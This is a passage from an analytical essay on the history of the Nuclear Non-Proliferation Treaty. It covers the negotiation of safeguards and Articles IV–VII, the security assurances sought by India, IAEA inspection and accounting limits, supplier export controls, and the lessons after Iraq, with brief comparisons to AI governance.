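At first the United States did not insist on inspections. William Foster, who led the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, suggested in July 1965 that all non-nuclear parties should have to accept IAEA safeguards, but America's allies expected other states to reject this as discriminatory. The American draft of August 1965 therefore asked parties only to help apply safeguards. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission was "dismayed", and influential members of Congress also wanted something stronger.

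Canada thought the same inspections should apply to every state. Britain refused, because inspectors in its civil plants would also have had access to its military programme. By July 1966 the United States held that non-nuclear-weapon states should accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. Foster told Roshchin that the Senate would not approve a treaty without safeguards.

The most stubborn dispute over inspections was with America's allies. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany had pooled their civil nuclear industries in the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which had its own inspectors. Five of the six would join the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states, and they saw no reason to admit a second set of inspectors. The Soviet Union distrusted Euratom because all its members belonged to NATO. Gromyko said control was a matter for international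 organizations, not blocs.

The United States proposed that the IAEA check Euratom's work without repeating it, and that the two organizations have three years to agree on how. If they failed, IAEA safeguards would apply automatically. Euratom's members called this the "guillotine" and rejected it. In April 1967 the Americans accepted a West German text that kept the three-year limit but left out what would happen when it ran out. Roshchin then criticized that omission.

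Belgium proposed most of the solution that summer. Each state would make an agreement with the IAEA "either individually or in association with other States", so Euratom's members could negotiate together without the treaty mentioning Euratom. Those members would also put off ratifying until they had an agreement they liked. A Soviet diplomat told the British that Euratom was useful for keeping the Germans from making nuclear weapons, and that Belgian or Dutch inspectors would probably be reliable in German plants. The Belgian initiative collapsed because West Germany would not discuss it without France, which refused to attend. But the final Article III uses nearly the same phrase, "either individually or together with other States".

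The article sets deadlines for accepting safeguards. Talks with the IAEA had to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and each agreement had to take effect within 18 months after its talks began. All parties also promise not to export nuclear material or specialized equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material.

In April 1967 the United States and Britain offered to place their peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, to soften the complaint that only non-nuclear-weapon states would have to admit inspectors. Gromyko refused to do the same for the Soviet Union. He told Rusk that the treaty was discriminatory by nature and that everyone should simply acknowledge it.

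### Mexico's amendments

The superpowers' draft treaty of 24 August 1967 offered little to states without nuclear weapons. It had an article on peaceful nuclear energy, but it mentioned disarmament, peaceful nuclear explosions and regional nuclear-free zones only in its preamble, which was not binding.

On 19 September Mexico's delegate, Ambassador Castañeda, proposed turning those hopes into obligations. Mexico had some standing on the subject because Latin American states had that year concluded the Treaty of Tlatelolco, banning nuclear weapons from their region. Castañeda asked for a stronger article on peaceful uses and new articles on peaceful nuclear explosions, nuclear-weapon-free zones and disarmament. He also wanted the treaty to require some 60 ratifications before taking effect, and two non-nuclear states to be among the governments keeping the official copies. The superpowers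 settled on 40 ratifications besides those of the nuclear powers, and chose themselves and Britain to keep the copies.

Brazil, Burma, India and Sweden also proposed amendments, which the U.S. Department of State's history of the agency describes as "obviously unacceptable". The co-chairmen gave Mexico's proposals the closest attention, perhaps because Mexico wanted to improve the treaty and did not question its basic division between states with and without nuclear weapons.

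Article IV was the first article to change. The Soviet Union had proposed an article on peaceful uses in May 1967, but Foster wanted to save it as a later concession to the non-nuclear countries, because it was "better for them to argue about this than to attack mandatory safeguards". He agreed to include it in June, as part of a package in which Moscow dropped demands that Washington disliked. The U.S. Department of State's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) presented the article to other governments as the result of "many suggestions" by non-nuclear-weapon countries and traced the idea to Tlatelolco. That may also be true, even though Foster had meant to use the article as a bargaining chip.

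The August draft recognized two rights: to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and to take part in "the fullest possible exchange of information" about it. Mexico wanted the treaty to say that states able to help had "the duty to contribute". The American delegation feared an "open-ended obligation", and Roshchin agreed that "duty" was unacceptable, so they changed the phrase to "cooperate in contributing". Washington also suggested that states might only be "encouraged" to contribute, but the stronger wording stayed.

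By November the co-chairmen had agreed on a text, reproduced in a U.S. Department of State cable, that still provided only for exchanging information. In the final Article IV, parties also undertake to facilitate the exchange of equipment and materials, with "due consideration for the needs of the developing areas". Burns (1969), who had represented Canada in Geneva, reports in *The Nonproliferation Treaty* that the superpowers accepted several amendments during the General Assembly debate in the spring of 1968 to meet the wishes of non-nuclear states. American officials had tried to head off further Mexican amendments there but only partly succeeded, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified papers.

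The article does not specify an amount, price or supplier. Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had made a much more concrete proposal in August 1967. The nuclear powers would sell fissile material for peaceful use below the world price, and part of the payments would go to a UN fund for developing countries. The American delegation called this an expensive "bribe" for joining the treaty and a "grandstand play for non-aligned audiences". Moscow also disliked the proposal but preferred to let others defeat it.

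### Explosions for peaceful purposes

Article V deals with peaceful nuclear explosions, an idea that has since been abandoned. In the 1960s some governments hoped to use nuclear explosives for earth-moving and other engineering work, and the United States had a research programme for this called Plowshare. The American negotiators wanted to ban non-nuclear-weapon states from making such devices. Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, argued that a peaceful device was indistinguishable from a bomb, and that any country that exploded one would have joined the nuclear club whatever its stated purpose. He was worried mainly about India.

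Britain and Canada at first thought a ban on peaceful nuclear explosions was unfair. In return for the ban, the Americans offered that once such explosions became practical, the nuclear powers would carry them out for other countries while keeping custody of the devices. The August 1967 draft stated this as an intention in the preamble. Mexico wanted it in an article, with all requests going through international bodies so that no one could favour some countries over others. The superpowers accepted the article but kept the option of bilateral deals, and promised that prices would exclude the cost of research. Britain had already said it did not expect to be able to provide the service.

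The offer in Article V did not help Brazil and India, which wanted to build the devices themselves. It was also worth little to other countries. American officials believed that the 1963 treaty banning tests in the air, under water and in space already prohibited almost all significant uses of the explosions, and they did not yet know whether the remaining uses would ever be economic. No country ever obtained an explosion under Article V.

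### The promise to negotiate

Mexico's most ambitious amendment was on disarmament. Under it, each nuclear-weapon state would "pursue negotiations in good faith, with all speed and perseverance" towards agreements to ban all nuclear tests, stop making nuclear weapons, destroy the stockpiles and remove the weapons and their delivery vehicles from national arsenals. These states would also seek a treaty on general and complete disarmament, the old UN goal of abolishing national armed forces along with their weapons. Castañeda complained that the preamble did not mention a test ban and referred to nuclear disarmament only as part of that distant goal.

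The co-chairmen reduced this in stages during October and November 1967:

1. Fisher and Roshchin agreed to name no specific measures. Mexico's list included a complete test ban, which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Atomic Energy Commission now opposed.
2. Roshchin's redraft kept the phrase "with all speed and perseverance" and applied only to nuclear-weapon states. Washington replaced it with a text that dropped the phrase and applied to "each of the Parties", so that Mexico would owe the same duty as the United States.
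3. Washington wanted the parties to seek "verifiable agreements". Moscow refused to accept "verifiable", and the Americans thought that they needed the word wherever the text mentioned agreements. Both problems went away when they replaced "agreements" with "effective measures".

The third change matters because it weakened the duty to negotiate. Mexico wanted the nuclear powers to negotiate until they had agreements to stop making nuclear weapons and destroy those they had. The new text only requires the parties to negotiate about measures. This change resulted partly from a dispute over one adjective.

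The non-aligned states won some concessions in 1968. In the final Article VI, parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on measures to end the arms race "at an early date" and on "nuclear disarmament". The November text had no date and said only "disarmament". Under the final text, the review conference also examines the purposes stated in the preamble as well as the articles, a change Britain had asked for. Foster had thought this could partly make up for the missing list of measures. Moscow had opposed the change in November because it doubted general disarmament would come soon.

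Mexico obtained Article VII with little opposition. The article confirms that states may conclude regional treaties to keep nuclear weapons out of their territories. In 1966, the United States had thought the provision unnecessary because nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevented such agreements.

Meanwhile the co-chairmen kept the rest of the committee waiting. Moscow would not let its delegation present the agreed changes until the two sides had settled Article III, because it feared a new flow of amendments. At an informal meeting on 16 November the Romanian delegate, the only communist member to withhold support from the draft, complained that there had been no dialogue at all. A Swedish delegate privately warned the Americans of "deep and growing resentment" among the non-aligned members.

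### A guarantee that did not satisfy India

India's main worry was China, which was not going to sign the treaty. A country that gave up nuclear weapons next to a nuclear-armed rival wanted to know who would defend it.

In February 1966 Kosygin proposed a clause in which the nuclear powers would promise never to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries that had none on their territory. Most of the non-aligned members liked this, but the Americans did not, because it would have excluded allies such as West Germany that hosted American weapons. The Joint Chiefs opposed any such pledge because it would reduce the deterrent effect of American nuclear superiority. India also had little use for the clause, since China would not be bound by it.

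India wanted a promise of help against nuclear threats. In the spring of 1967 L. K. Jha, secretary to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, took draft declarations to Moscow, Washington and London. The Soviet Union had offered to state that a nuclear attack would oblige the Security Council to act immediately. Jha objected that the Council might be slow or blocked by a veto. His own draft would have had the United States promise "prompt effective and adequate action" against any nuclear threat, whatever the merits of the underlying dispute.

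India's foreign minister, M. C. Chagla, told Foster that India could be bombed out of existence before the United Nations had finished debating. He wanted China to know that retaliation would be "instantaneous". Foster answered that the US constitution made this difficult.

The constitution was not the only obstacle. Rusk told Gromyko in June that the Soviet Union might support China in a war with India, and that he did not want a nuclear war with Moscow just to get India's signature on the treaty. A month earlier he had postponed the question of assurances, saying that Washington would need to offer them only if it could not get a treaty without them.

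The result was Security Council Resolution 255 of 19 June 1968, adopted two days after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain read declarations to the Council. In it, the Council recognized that nuclear aggression against a non-nuclear-weapon state, or the threat of it, would create a situation in which the Council "would have to act immediately", a phrase close to the Soviet offer of 1967. The Council also welcomed the three powers' intention to "provide or support immediate assistance", wording Foster's agency had used for a possible treaty clause in 1965.

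The guarantee repeated terms India had already rejected. Help would come through the Council, where any of the three powers could still veto it, and the text did not specify what that help would be. The guarantee also covered only parties to the treaty, so India would have had to give up its nuclear option to qualify. India, then a member of the Council, abstained.

The superpowers probably could not have offered more without treating India as an ally. A credible guarantee would have committed the United States to risk nuclear war over a border dispute in the Himalayas, and India had long chosen to belong to neither bloc.

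### The vote and the signatures

The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Israel, South Korea and Taiwan voted in favour, but all three later built nuclear weapons or moved in that direction, as the National Security Archive points out. On 1 July the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than 50 other countries signed the treaty in Washington, Moscow and London.

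The main absentees had different reasons:

- **India** wanted to keep its option to make nuclear weapons. An American summary of Gandhi's position mentions "China at her back, and Pakistan lurking on the sidelines". Her government also objected to inspections that did not apply to everyone.
- **Pakistan** would not sign because India would not.
- **Israel** wanted freedom to develop its own nuclear capability, although it had voted for the treaty.
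- **Brazil** called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty and wanted to make its own peaceful explosives. Argentina and Chile followed its example.
- **France** had decided by April 1967 not to sign. It told the General Assembly that it would behave as if it had.
- **China** called the draft a "hoax" and a product of American-Soviet "collusion".

Some American allies also hesitated. Australian atomic energy officials believed they could build a weapon "on short notice", and the prime minister did not want to give up that option for 25 years without knowing how the region would develop. Italian officials complained that the treaty gave non-nuclear nations "second-class status". West Germany wanted more assurances, although Johnson joked that "the Germans had practically written the Treaty as it stands now". Australia, Italy, Japan and West Germany had all signed by the time the treaty took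 effect in March 1970, but none ratified it before 1973.

### Whether the outsiders were paid or pressed

The obligations on the two sides were very uneven, as a list of who owes what makes plain.

| Provision | Who is bound | What they must do | Date or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Not acquire nuclear weapons | From the day they join |
| Article III | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Accept safeguards on all peaceful activities | Fixed deadlines for an agreement |
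| Article III | All parties | Not export to non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards | From the day they join |
| Article IV | All parties | Facilitate exchange; help if in a position to do so | None |
| Article V | All parties | Ensure that benefits of peaceful explosions are available | Talks "as soon as possible" |
| Article VI | All parties | Negotiate in good faith on disarmament | "At an early date" |
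| Article VII | Nobody | Confirms an existing right | None |
| Resolution 255 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | State their intention to assist victims | None |

The states without nuclear weapons accepted duties that an inspector could check, in return for promises that depended on others' judgement of what was possible or timely. The main exception is Article I, which bans the nuclear powers from passing on weapons, something those powers had no wish to do anyway.

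Many of the states that joined had no prospect of building a bomb, so they gave up little, and they still gained from a rule that also bound their neighbours. Article IV left members without nuclear weapons free to develop enrichment and reprocessing under inspection. Just before the Assembly's vote, a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" inside the treaty, then leave it and quickly make weapons. For a government that wanted to keep the option of building weapons, that freedom may have been the most valuable part of the treaty.

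There is some evidence of pressure on states without nuclear weapons, but little evidence of open threats. In August 1965 Fisher drafted a congressional resolution that hinted at economic pressure on countries that went nuclear. The idea met strong opposition in the State Department, where one official objected that vague threats of retaliation were "at least as likely to backfire as to assist our effort". The pressure that worked was mostly procedural. The superpowers wrote the drafts in private, decided which amendments to answer, and kept other states waiting until they had finished negotiating with each other.

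The best terms went to states that could have made trouble for the treaty and that one of the superpowers was already defending. West Germany got a say in NATO's nuclear planning, written assurances about reactor fuel and an arrangement for Euratom. The treaty mentions none of these by name. In February 1966 the State Department's planning staff predicted that India and West Germany were likely to oppose a treaty and that Washington would need a wider programme of military aid, guarantees and stronger alliances. Washington could offer these to West Germany through NATO, but it had no alliance with India and did not want one.

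Premise 2 is therefore true of most states, but not of some of those that mattered most. Much of the world accepted the rule in return for modest concessions that they had largely proposed themselves, and the allies that could have built a bomb got better terms outside the treaty. India asked for a guarantee that no one would give, and Pakistan's decision on whether to join depended on India's. Israel preferred its own weapon to anything on offer. The bargain failed to win over the governments that had the strongest reasons to want a bomb and no ally committed to using one for them.

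## How inspections and export controls gave the rule force

Article III of the NPT enforces the ban on new nuclear weapons in two ways. Inspections verify what a state has. The export rule was a mild first version of denial, which means withholding what a state needs to build weapons. It was mild because it only made safeguards a condition of sale. Premise 3 is that both verification and denial work.

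Inspections require a government's consent, but exporters can refuse to sell to any country. For India, Israel and Pakistan, which stayed outside the treaty, export controls were almost the only part of the system that mattered.

### What inspectors count

Under the IAEA's 1965 system, a government accepted safeguards on particular reactors or batches of fuel, usually because a foreign supplier insisted. It could still run other plants without inspection. The standard agreement for NPT members, which the agency published in 1972, does not allow that. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces both texts.

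The state records the nuclear material that enters, leaves and remains at each plant, and reports these accounts to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own records, count and weigh containers, and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, cameras monitor storage areas, and seals on containers and reactors show whether anyone has opened them.

Inspections are meant to raise an alarm, since inspectors cannot stop a state from diverting its own nuclear material. The 1972 agreement aims at "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", and at deterring governments by the risk of being caught early (Cochran, 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The agreement defined neither term. An advisory group of technical experts supplied numbers in 1977, and the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines.

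The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". The figure allows for losses during manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a weapon, and sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion.

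| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Either of these inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

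These numbers partly reflect the IAEA's budget. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that a bomb can be made with less than 8 kilograms of plutonium, and that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes it as chronically short of money.

Cochran is puzzled by the last column, since a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in well under a month. The estimates do assume the worst case, in which the state has already built its workshops and tested everything but the nuclear parts. Even so, he doubts that a week or a month would be enough time for the IAEA to report to its board, let alone for diplomats to act. He also wrote in 2005 that inspections were less frequent than the goals required, because the agency lacked resources and member states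 resisted.

That resistance shaped the 1972 agreement. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must protect commercial secrets. A government can reject individual inspectors and require inspectors to study sensitive designs on its own premises. It may also take material out of safeguards for non-explosive military uses, such as submarine fuel, if it tells the agency. Countries with large nuclear industries would probably have refused a stricter text.

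### An error of one per cent

Inspectors can check an ordinary power station fairly easily. Its fuel comes in sealed assemblies, so they can count them and see whether any are missing. A reprocessing plant is much harder to check because it dissolves the fuel. The plutonium then flows through tanks and pipes, and some of it sticks to the equipment or leaves with the waste.

For such plants the accounts depend on a quantity called material unaccounted for:

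material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Inspectors expect some difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material, even when nobody has taken any, because measurements are never perfect. They have to decide whether the difference is too large for measurement error to explain.

Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building an irresistible terrorist target, experts say*. Cochran puts the usual discrepancy at reprocessing plants at between 0.5 and 1 per cent of what passes through. For a plant of Rokkasho's capacity, that would leave 40 to 80 kilograms in doubt each year, or five to ten significant quantities.

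The problem is worse than "ten bombs' worth" suggests. If 80 kilograms is the standard deviation, the accounts and the stock would disagree by more than that in about one year out of three, even when nothing had been diverted. Inspectors cannot accuse a government that often. If they accept one false alarm in twenty years, they have to overlook any shortfall below about 130 kilograms. A diversion would then have to reach about 260 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, before they had a 95 per cent chance of noticing it from the accounts.

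Taking stock more often helps. In one month the same plant handles about 670 kilograms, and 1 per cent of that is just under one significant quantity. But an instrument that reads slightly low will do so every month, and these errors add up over the year. Frequent stocktaking is therefore better at exposing one large theft than many small ones.

Japan has had this problem. In January 2003 the newspaper Dawn reported that the country's older plant at Tokai had extracted 6,890 kilograms of plutonium since 1977, 206 kilograms less than estimated. An official mainly blamed poor measurement and miscalculation. That is plausible, and the IAEA has concluded every year since 2004 that all of Japan's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Still, the missing amount was 25 significant quantities, and the accounts alone could not have shown whether the cause was error or theft.

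The IAEA therefore looks for signs that plutonium has been moved as well as for missing weight. Inspectors study a plant's design to learn every route by which plutonium could leave, then put cameras, seals and instruments on those routes. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) traces how the agency learned to do this. At its first inspections of a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York in 1969, the inspectors mostly watched the operators read their instruments and copied down the readings. They took their methods from the plant's customers, whose agents were already there to make sure electricity companies got back the plutonium they were owed.

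At a small German plant in Karlsruhe, which ran from 1971 to 1990, inspectors were on duty or on call day and night. They copied data from the chart recorders on 25 tanks, so to deceive them, an operator would have had to falsify many charts consistently. The IAEA and Japan jointly run a laboratory inside the Rokkasho plant. These measures make diversion much riskier, but they can't measure how much material might have been diverted undetected.

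### The Indian explosion and the exporters' rules

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it argued that a peaceful explosion kept the promise. It had not signed the NPT, so better inspection of NPT members would have made no difference. The mistake was in the terms of sale, which relied on India's promise and gave inspectors no right to visit the reactor.

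Article III did not say which equipment counted as specialized, so in 1971 a committee of exporting countries under the Swiss official Claude Zangger began drawing up a list. The Zangger Committee published it in September 1974. It became known as the "trigger list" because selling any item on it triggers the requirement for IAEA safeguards. India's nuclear test made the list more urgent, but the committee had begun work before the test.

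The list had two serious gaps. France had not joined the NPT and took no part in the committee. The list also put no limit on what a country could buy if it accepted inspectors. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology, while French firms had agreements to supply reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. The buyers would have learned how to make fissile material from these plants, even though all of them would have been under safeguards.

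The main exporters, this time including France, therefore began meeting privately in London. The group started with seven governments: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. It later became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its guidelines, published in 1978, require a buyer to promise not to make any nuclear explosive, even for peaceful purposes, and to guard the material against theft. Exporters also agreed to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

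Refusing to sell plants did more to enforce the rule in these years than inspecting them. Under American pressure, France gave up its contract to supply a plant to South Korea in 1976 and a similar contract with Pakistan two years later. Inspectors could only have monitored these plants, and a government could have expelled them and kept the plants. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that the treaty also grew, from 46 members to 91 by 1975, and that the IAEA hired more professional staff.

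He also thinks the export controls held up surprisingly well against the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the engineer behind Pakistan's enrichment programme. That assessment is generous. Khan had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of a European enrichment company, and he took centrifuge designs home with him. Pakistan then bought many of the parts separately from European firms, often as items that no control list mentioned. The controls made Pakistan's programme slower and more expensive, but it still got the bomb, and Khan's network went on to sell centrifuge technology to other governments.

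### Why competitors held back and what buyers thought

The Soviet Union, the United States and several commercial rivals agreed to limit their own nuclear sales partly because each feared being undercut. If only one exporter insisted on safeguards, it would lose contracts to those that did not, so even a government that cared about proliferation had a reason to be lax. A common list of exports that required safeguards removed that reason, because an exporter could then be strict without losing much business.

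The Soviet Union needed little persuading to control its nuclear exports. It had become a cautious supplier after its experience with China, and it required customers to return their used reactor fuel so that they could not extract the plutonium.

The guidelines were also weaker than Washington wanted. The Americans had hoped to end sales of reprocessing plants altogether, but France and West Germany would not accept a ban. The suppliers compromised on "restraint," and each government still judged its own exports. Because the guidelines were matching national policies, France could follow them without joining the NPT, which it had rejected. Both France and West Germany soon announced that they would sell no more reprocessing plants, although West Germany's deal with Brazil went ahead.

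Many buyers saw the suppliers as a cartel, since they had met in secret and invited none of their customers. Some developing countries complained that they had accepted inspection of everything and still could not buy what Article IV, on peaceful nuclear energy, had led them to expect. The 1972 safeguards agreement partly supports them, since it requires inspections to avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development. The exporters answered that Article IV gives nobody a right to a particular sale. India, which had not joined the treaty, objected that countries with nuclear weapons were now deciding who could have modern technology. Its complaint lost some of its force in 2008, when the suppliers exempted India from one of their main rules.

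Refusing exports also weakened verification in one way. When a country outside the treaty buys a foreign reactor, the reactor comes under safeguards, but if exporters refuse, the country may build its own, which inspectors have no right to visit. India kept building reactors by itself after Canada withdrew its help. Brazil's navy developed centrifuges outside safeguards even though Brazil got its German contract. The suppliers were betting that the time they gained was worth more than the access for inspectors they lost, and they were probably right about countries with small industries.

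### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in its early days. Inspectors visited the country's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year, checked the reactor fuel there and found the accounts in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go wherever they liked. They found a large secret programme to enrich uranium by several methods, with some of the work in buildings at Tuwaitha itself.

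Iraq's accounts had been correct but incomplete. The IAEA had spent two decades getting better at measuring what governments declared, but Iraq had left its programme out of its declarations. Robichaud notes that the agency also learned in the 1990s that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium.

In 1993 the IAEA began a review called Programme 93+2, which divided the possible remedies into two parts, the first of which needed no new permission. The 1972 agreement gives the agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards apply to *all* material in peaceful activities, which must include material a government has not declared. On that basis inspectors could, for instance, wipe surfaces in a plant and analyse the dust. Enrichment plants shed microscopic particles, from which analysts can tell how far the operator has enriched the uranium. The physicist Marvin Miller,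 whom Cochran quotes, judged that this technique had "improved dramatically" the chance of catching a declared plant secretly making weapons-grade uranium.

Governments also changed the deadline for telling the IAEA about new plants. Under the old practice, as Ehinger and Johnson describe it, the agency could receive a plant's design as late as six months before the plant opened, when construction was nearly finished. Governments should now report a plant as soon as they decide to build it.

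The second part did need new permission, which the agency asked for in the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A government that accepts the protocol declares not only its nuclear material but also its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle, its factories for centrifuge parts and its exports of listed equipment. Inspectors may visit places outside the declared plants, normally with a day's notice, to check that the declaration is complete.

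Exporters also responded to Iraq. Much of its equipment had come from Western companies, and some of it was ordinary industrial machinery that no nuclear export list covered. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a second list for equipment with both nuclear and other uses. It also agreed to withhold new reactors and fuel from any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not put all its nuclear activities under safeguards. Inspections changed more than export controls in the 1990s, because Iraq had shown that a determined buyer could get around the controls by buying one machine at a time.

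### How many accepted, and what can still be hidden

The Additional Protocol is voluntary. By June 2026, 140 states had both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, according to a statement to the IAEA's board by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026). At the end of 2024, 47 states had the agreement but not the protocol, including Brazil, which enriches uranium, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. The agency can verify declared material in such countries, but Japan's diplomats told the board that it cannot credibly rule out a hidden programme.

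After a country joins, the IAEA must evaluate everything it knows about that country before it may reach the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. In its report for 2025, it reached that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The conclusion means only that the agency found no sign of anything hidden, which is weaker than proof that nothing is.

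A small centrifuge plant is the hardest thing for inspectors to find because it fits into an ordinary building, uses little electricity and releases almost nothing into the air. They usually need a tip from an intelligence service or a defector to know where to look. Design work on the non-nuclear parts of a weapon is also hard to detect, since it need not involve any nuclear material. Some countries with hardly any nuclear material still have an outdated agreement that exempts them from most reporting, and the European Union complained in June that the IAEA can draw no conclusions about them.

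A government can also stop cooperating. In 2025 inspectors could not verify the stock of highly enriched uranium that Iran had earlier declared. The IAEA cannot punish a government for this. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five security agreements and their lessons for AI, explains that the IAEA's board can only refer a case to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorize force. Any permanent member can veto either measure.

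So premise 3 is true of declared material in ordinary plants, but much less reliable for large reprocessing plants and for anything a government hides. Exporters have been able to delay a determined state by refusing to supply it, but refusal alone has rarely stopped one. The delay was often useful because it gave governments time to apply pressure or change their minds.

### Whether weak rules can be relied on to harden

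The history of safeguards is the best evidence for Robichaud's lesson that weak early rules can harden. The 1997 system would have had a fair chance of finding Iraq's programme, which the 1970 system could not have found. This improvement did not require amending the NPT, because its drafters had written a broad duty to accept safeguards on all peaceful activities and left the practice to later agreements. A narrow duty would have been harder to strengthen this way.

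But the improvement took 29 years, from the signing of the treaty to the Additional Protocol, and South Africa and Pakistan built their first weapons in that time. Each big step followed a failure, and the failure of 1991 came to light partly by luck. Inspectors got into Iraq's secret buildings because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost. Without that war, the IAEA might have gone on certifying the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha until Iraq tested a bomb.

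The nuclear regime could work slowly because a country that starts from nothing needs years to build an enrichment plant. Rules that lagged several years behind the cheats still caught up with some of them. A choke point in computing power would not by itself give AI regulators three decades to act.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also began without inspectors, and it still has no formal process for inspections. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme under the convention until defectors exposed it. The revelation was at least as great a shock as Iraq's nuclear programme, yet the United States later rejected a proposed verification system, partly to protect companies' proprietary information. The IAEA historian Röhrlich observes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the nuclear regime adopted the instruments states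 were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones. Enough states were willing to accept stronger verification after Iraq, but not after the Soviet disclosures.

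## How much of the restraint was the treaty's doing

Export controls and inspections could slow a determined government, but most governments that could have built a bomb never became that determined. According to premise 4, the NPT deserves some of the credit, because some states would have built a bomb without its rule.

### What forecasters expected and what happened

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote that every country able to make atomic weapons had so far given in to the temptation. Robichaud quotes him in Asterisk as an example of the belief that only a lack of technology kept countries from building them.

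Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed six decades of American intelligence estimates and English-language scholarship and found that the forecasts were consistently too pessimistic, with independent experts more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. Until the mid-1960s, the main mistake was to assume that countries able to build a bomb intended to build one. India's 1974 test set off another round of pessimistic forecasts. The CIA had expected only one more country to cross the nuclear threshold in the decade to 1976, but a year after the test it listed ten that might.

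Forecasters had, however, listed every country that eventually built the bomb as a suspect, although often with the wrong date. Four of the eight countries that McNamara named to Kennedy in 1963 went on to build one: China, Israel, India and South Africa. The other four, among them Australia, Japan and West Germany, never did. Country specialists predicted nuclear proliferation better than generalists in forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that covered up to 25 years, according to *Long range subjective probability* (2016).

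*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts some 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen of them launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. The table below groups the better-known cases by the decade in which each country's interest became serious. The dates are approximate because governments hid this work and historians disagree about when countries moved from exploring weapons to pursuing them.

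| Decade | Built weapons | Did not build weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Germany, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland |
| 1950s | France, China, Israel | Australia, Italy, West Germany, Yugoslavia |
| 1960s | India | Egypt, Indonesia, Taiwan |
| 1970s | Pakistan, South Africa | Argentina, Brazil, Iraq, Libya, Romania, South Korea |
| 1980s | North Korea | Iran |
| Since 1990 | None | Syria |

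Eight governments began looking into the bomb in the treaty's first decade, more than in any other decade. Four of them (Iraq, Libya, Romania and South Korea) had joined the treaty by 1975. New interest declined only in the 1980s, after exporters had tightened their rules and Washington had begun to punish buyers. So signing the treaty did not by itself stop governments from looking into the bomb, although it may have affected how far they got.

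Four states built their first weapons after 1968. India, Pakistan and South Africa did so outside the treaty, and North Korea tested its first bomb three years after announcing that it was leaving. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. As far as anyone knows, that is true, but only barely, because North Korea secretly extracted plutonium while it was still a member.

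### Why members and outsiders are hard to compare

Treaty members pursued nuclear weapons less often than non-members, but that difference alone doesn't show how much the treaty restrained them. Governments chose whether to join, and those that did not want nuclear weapons were the most willing to sign.

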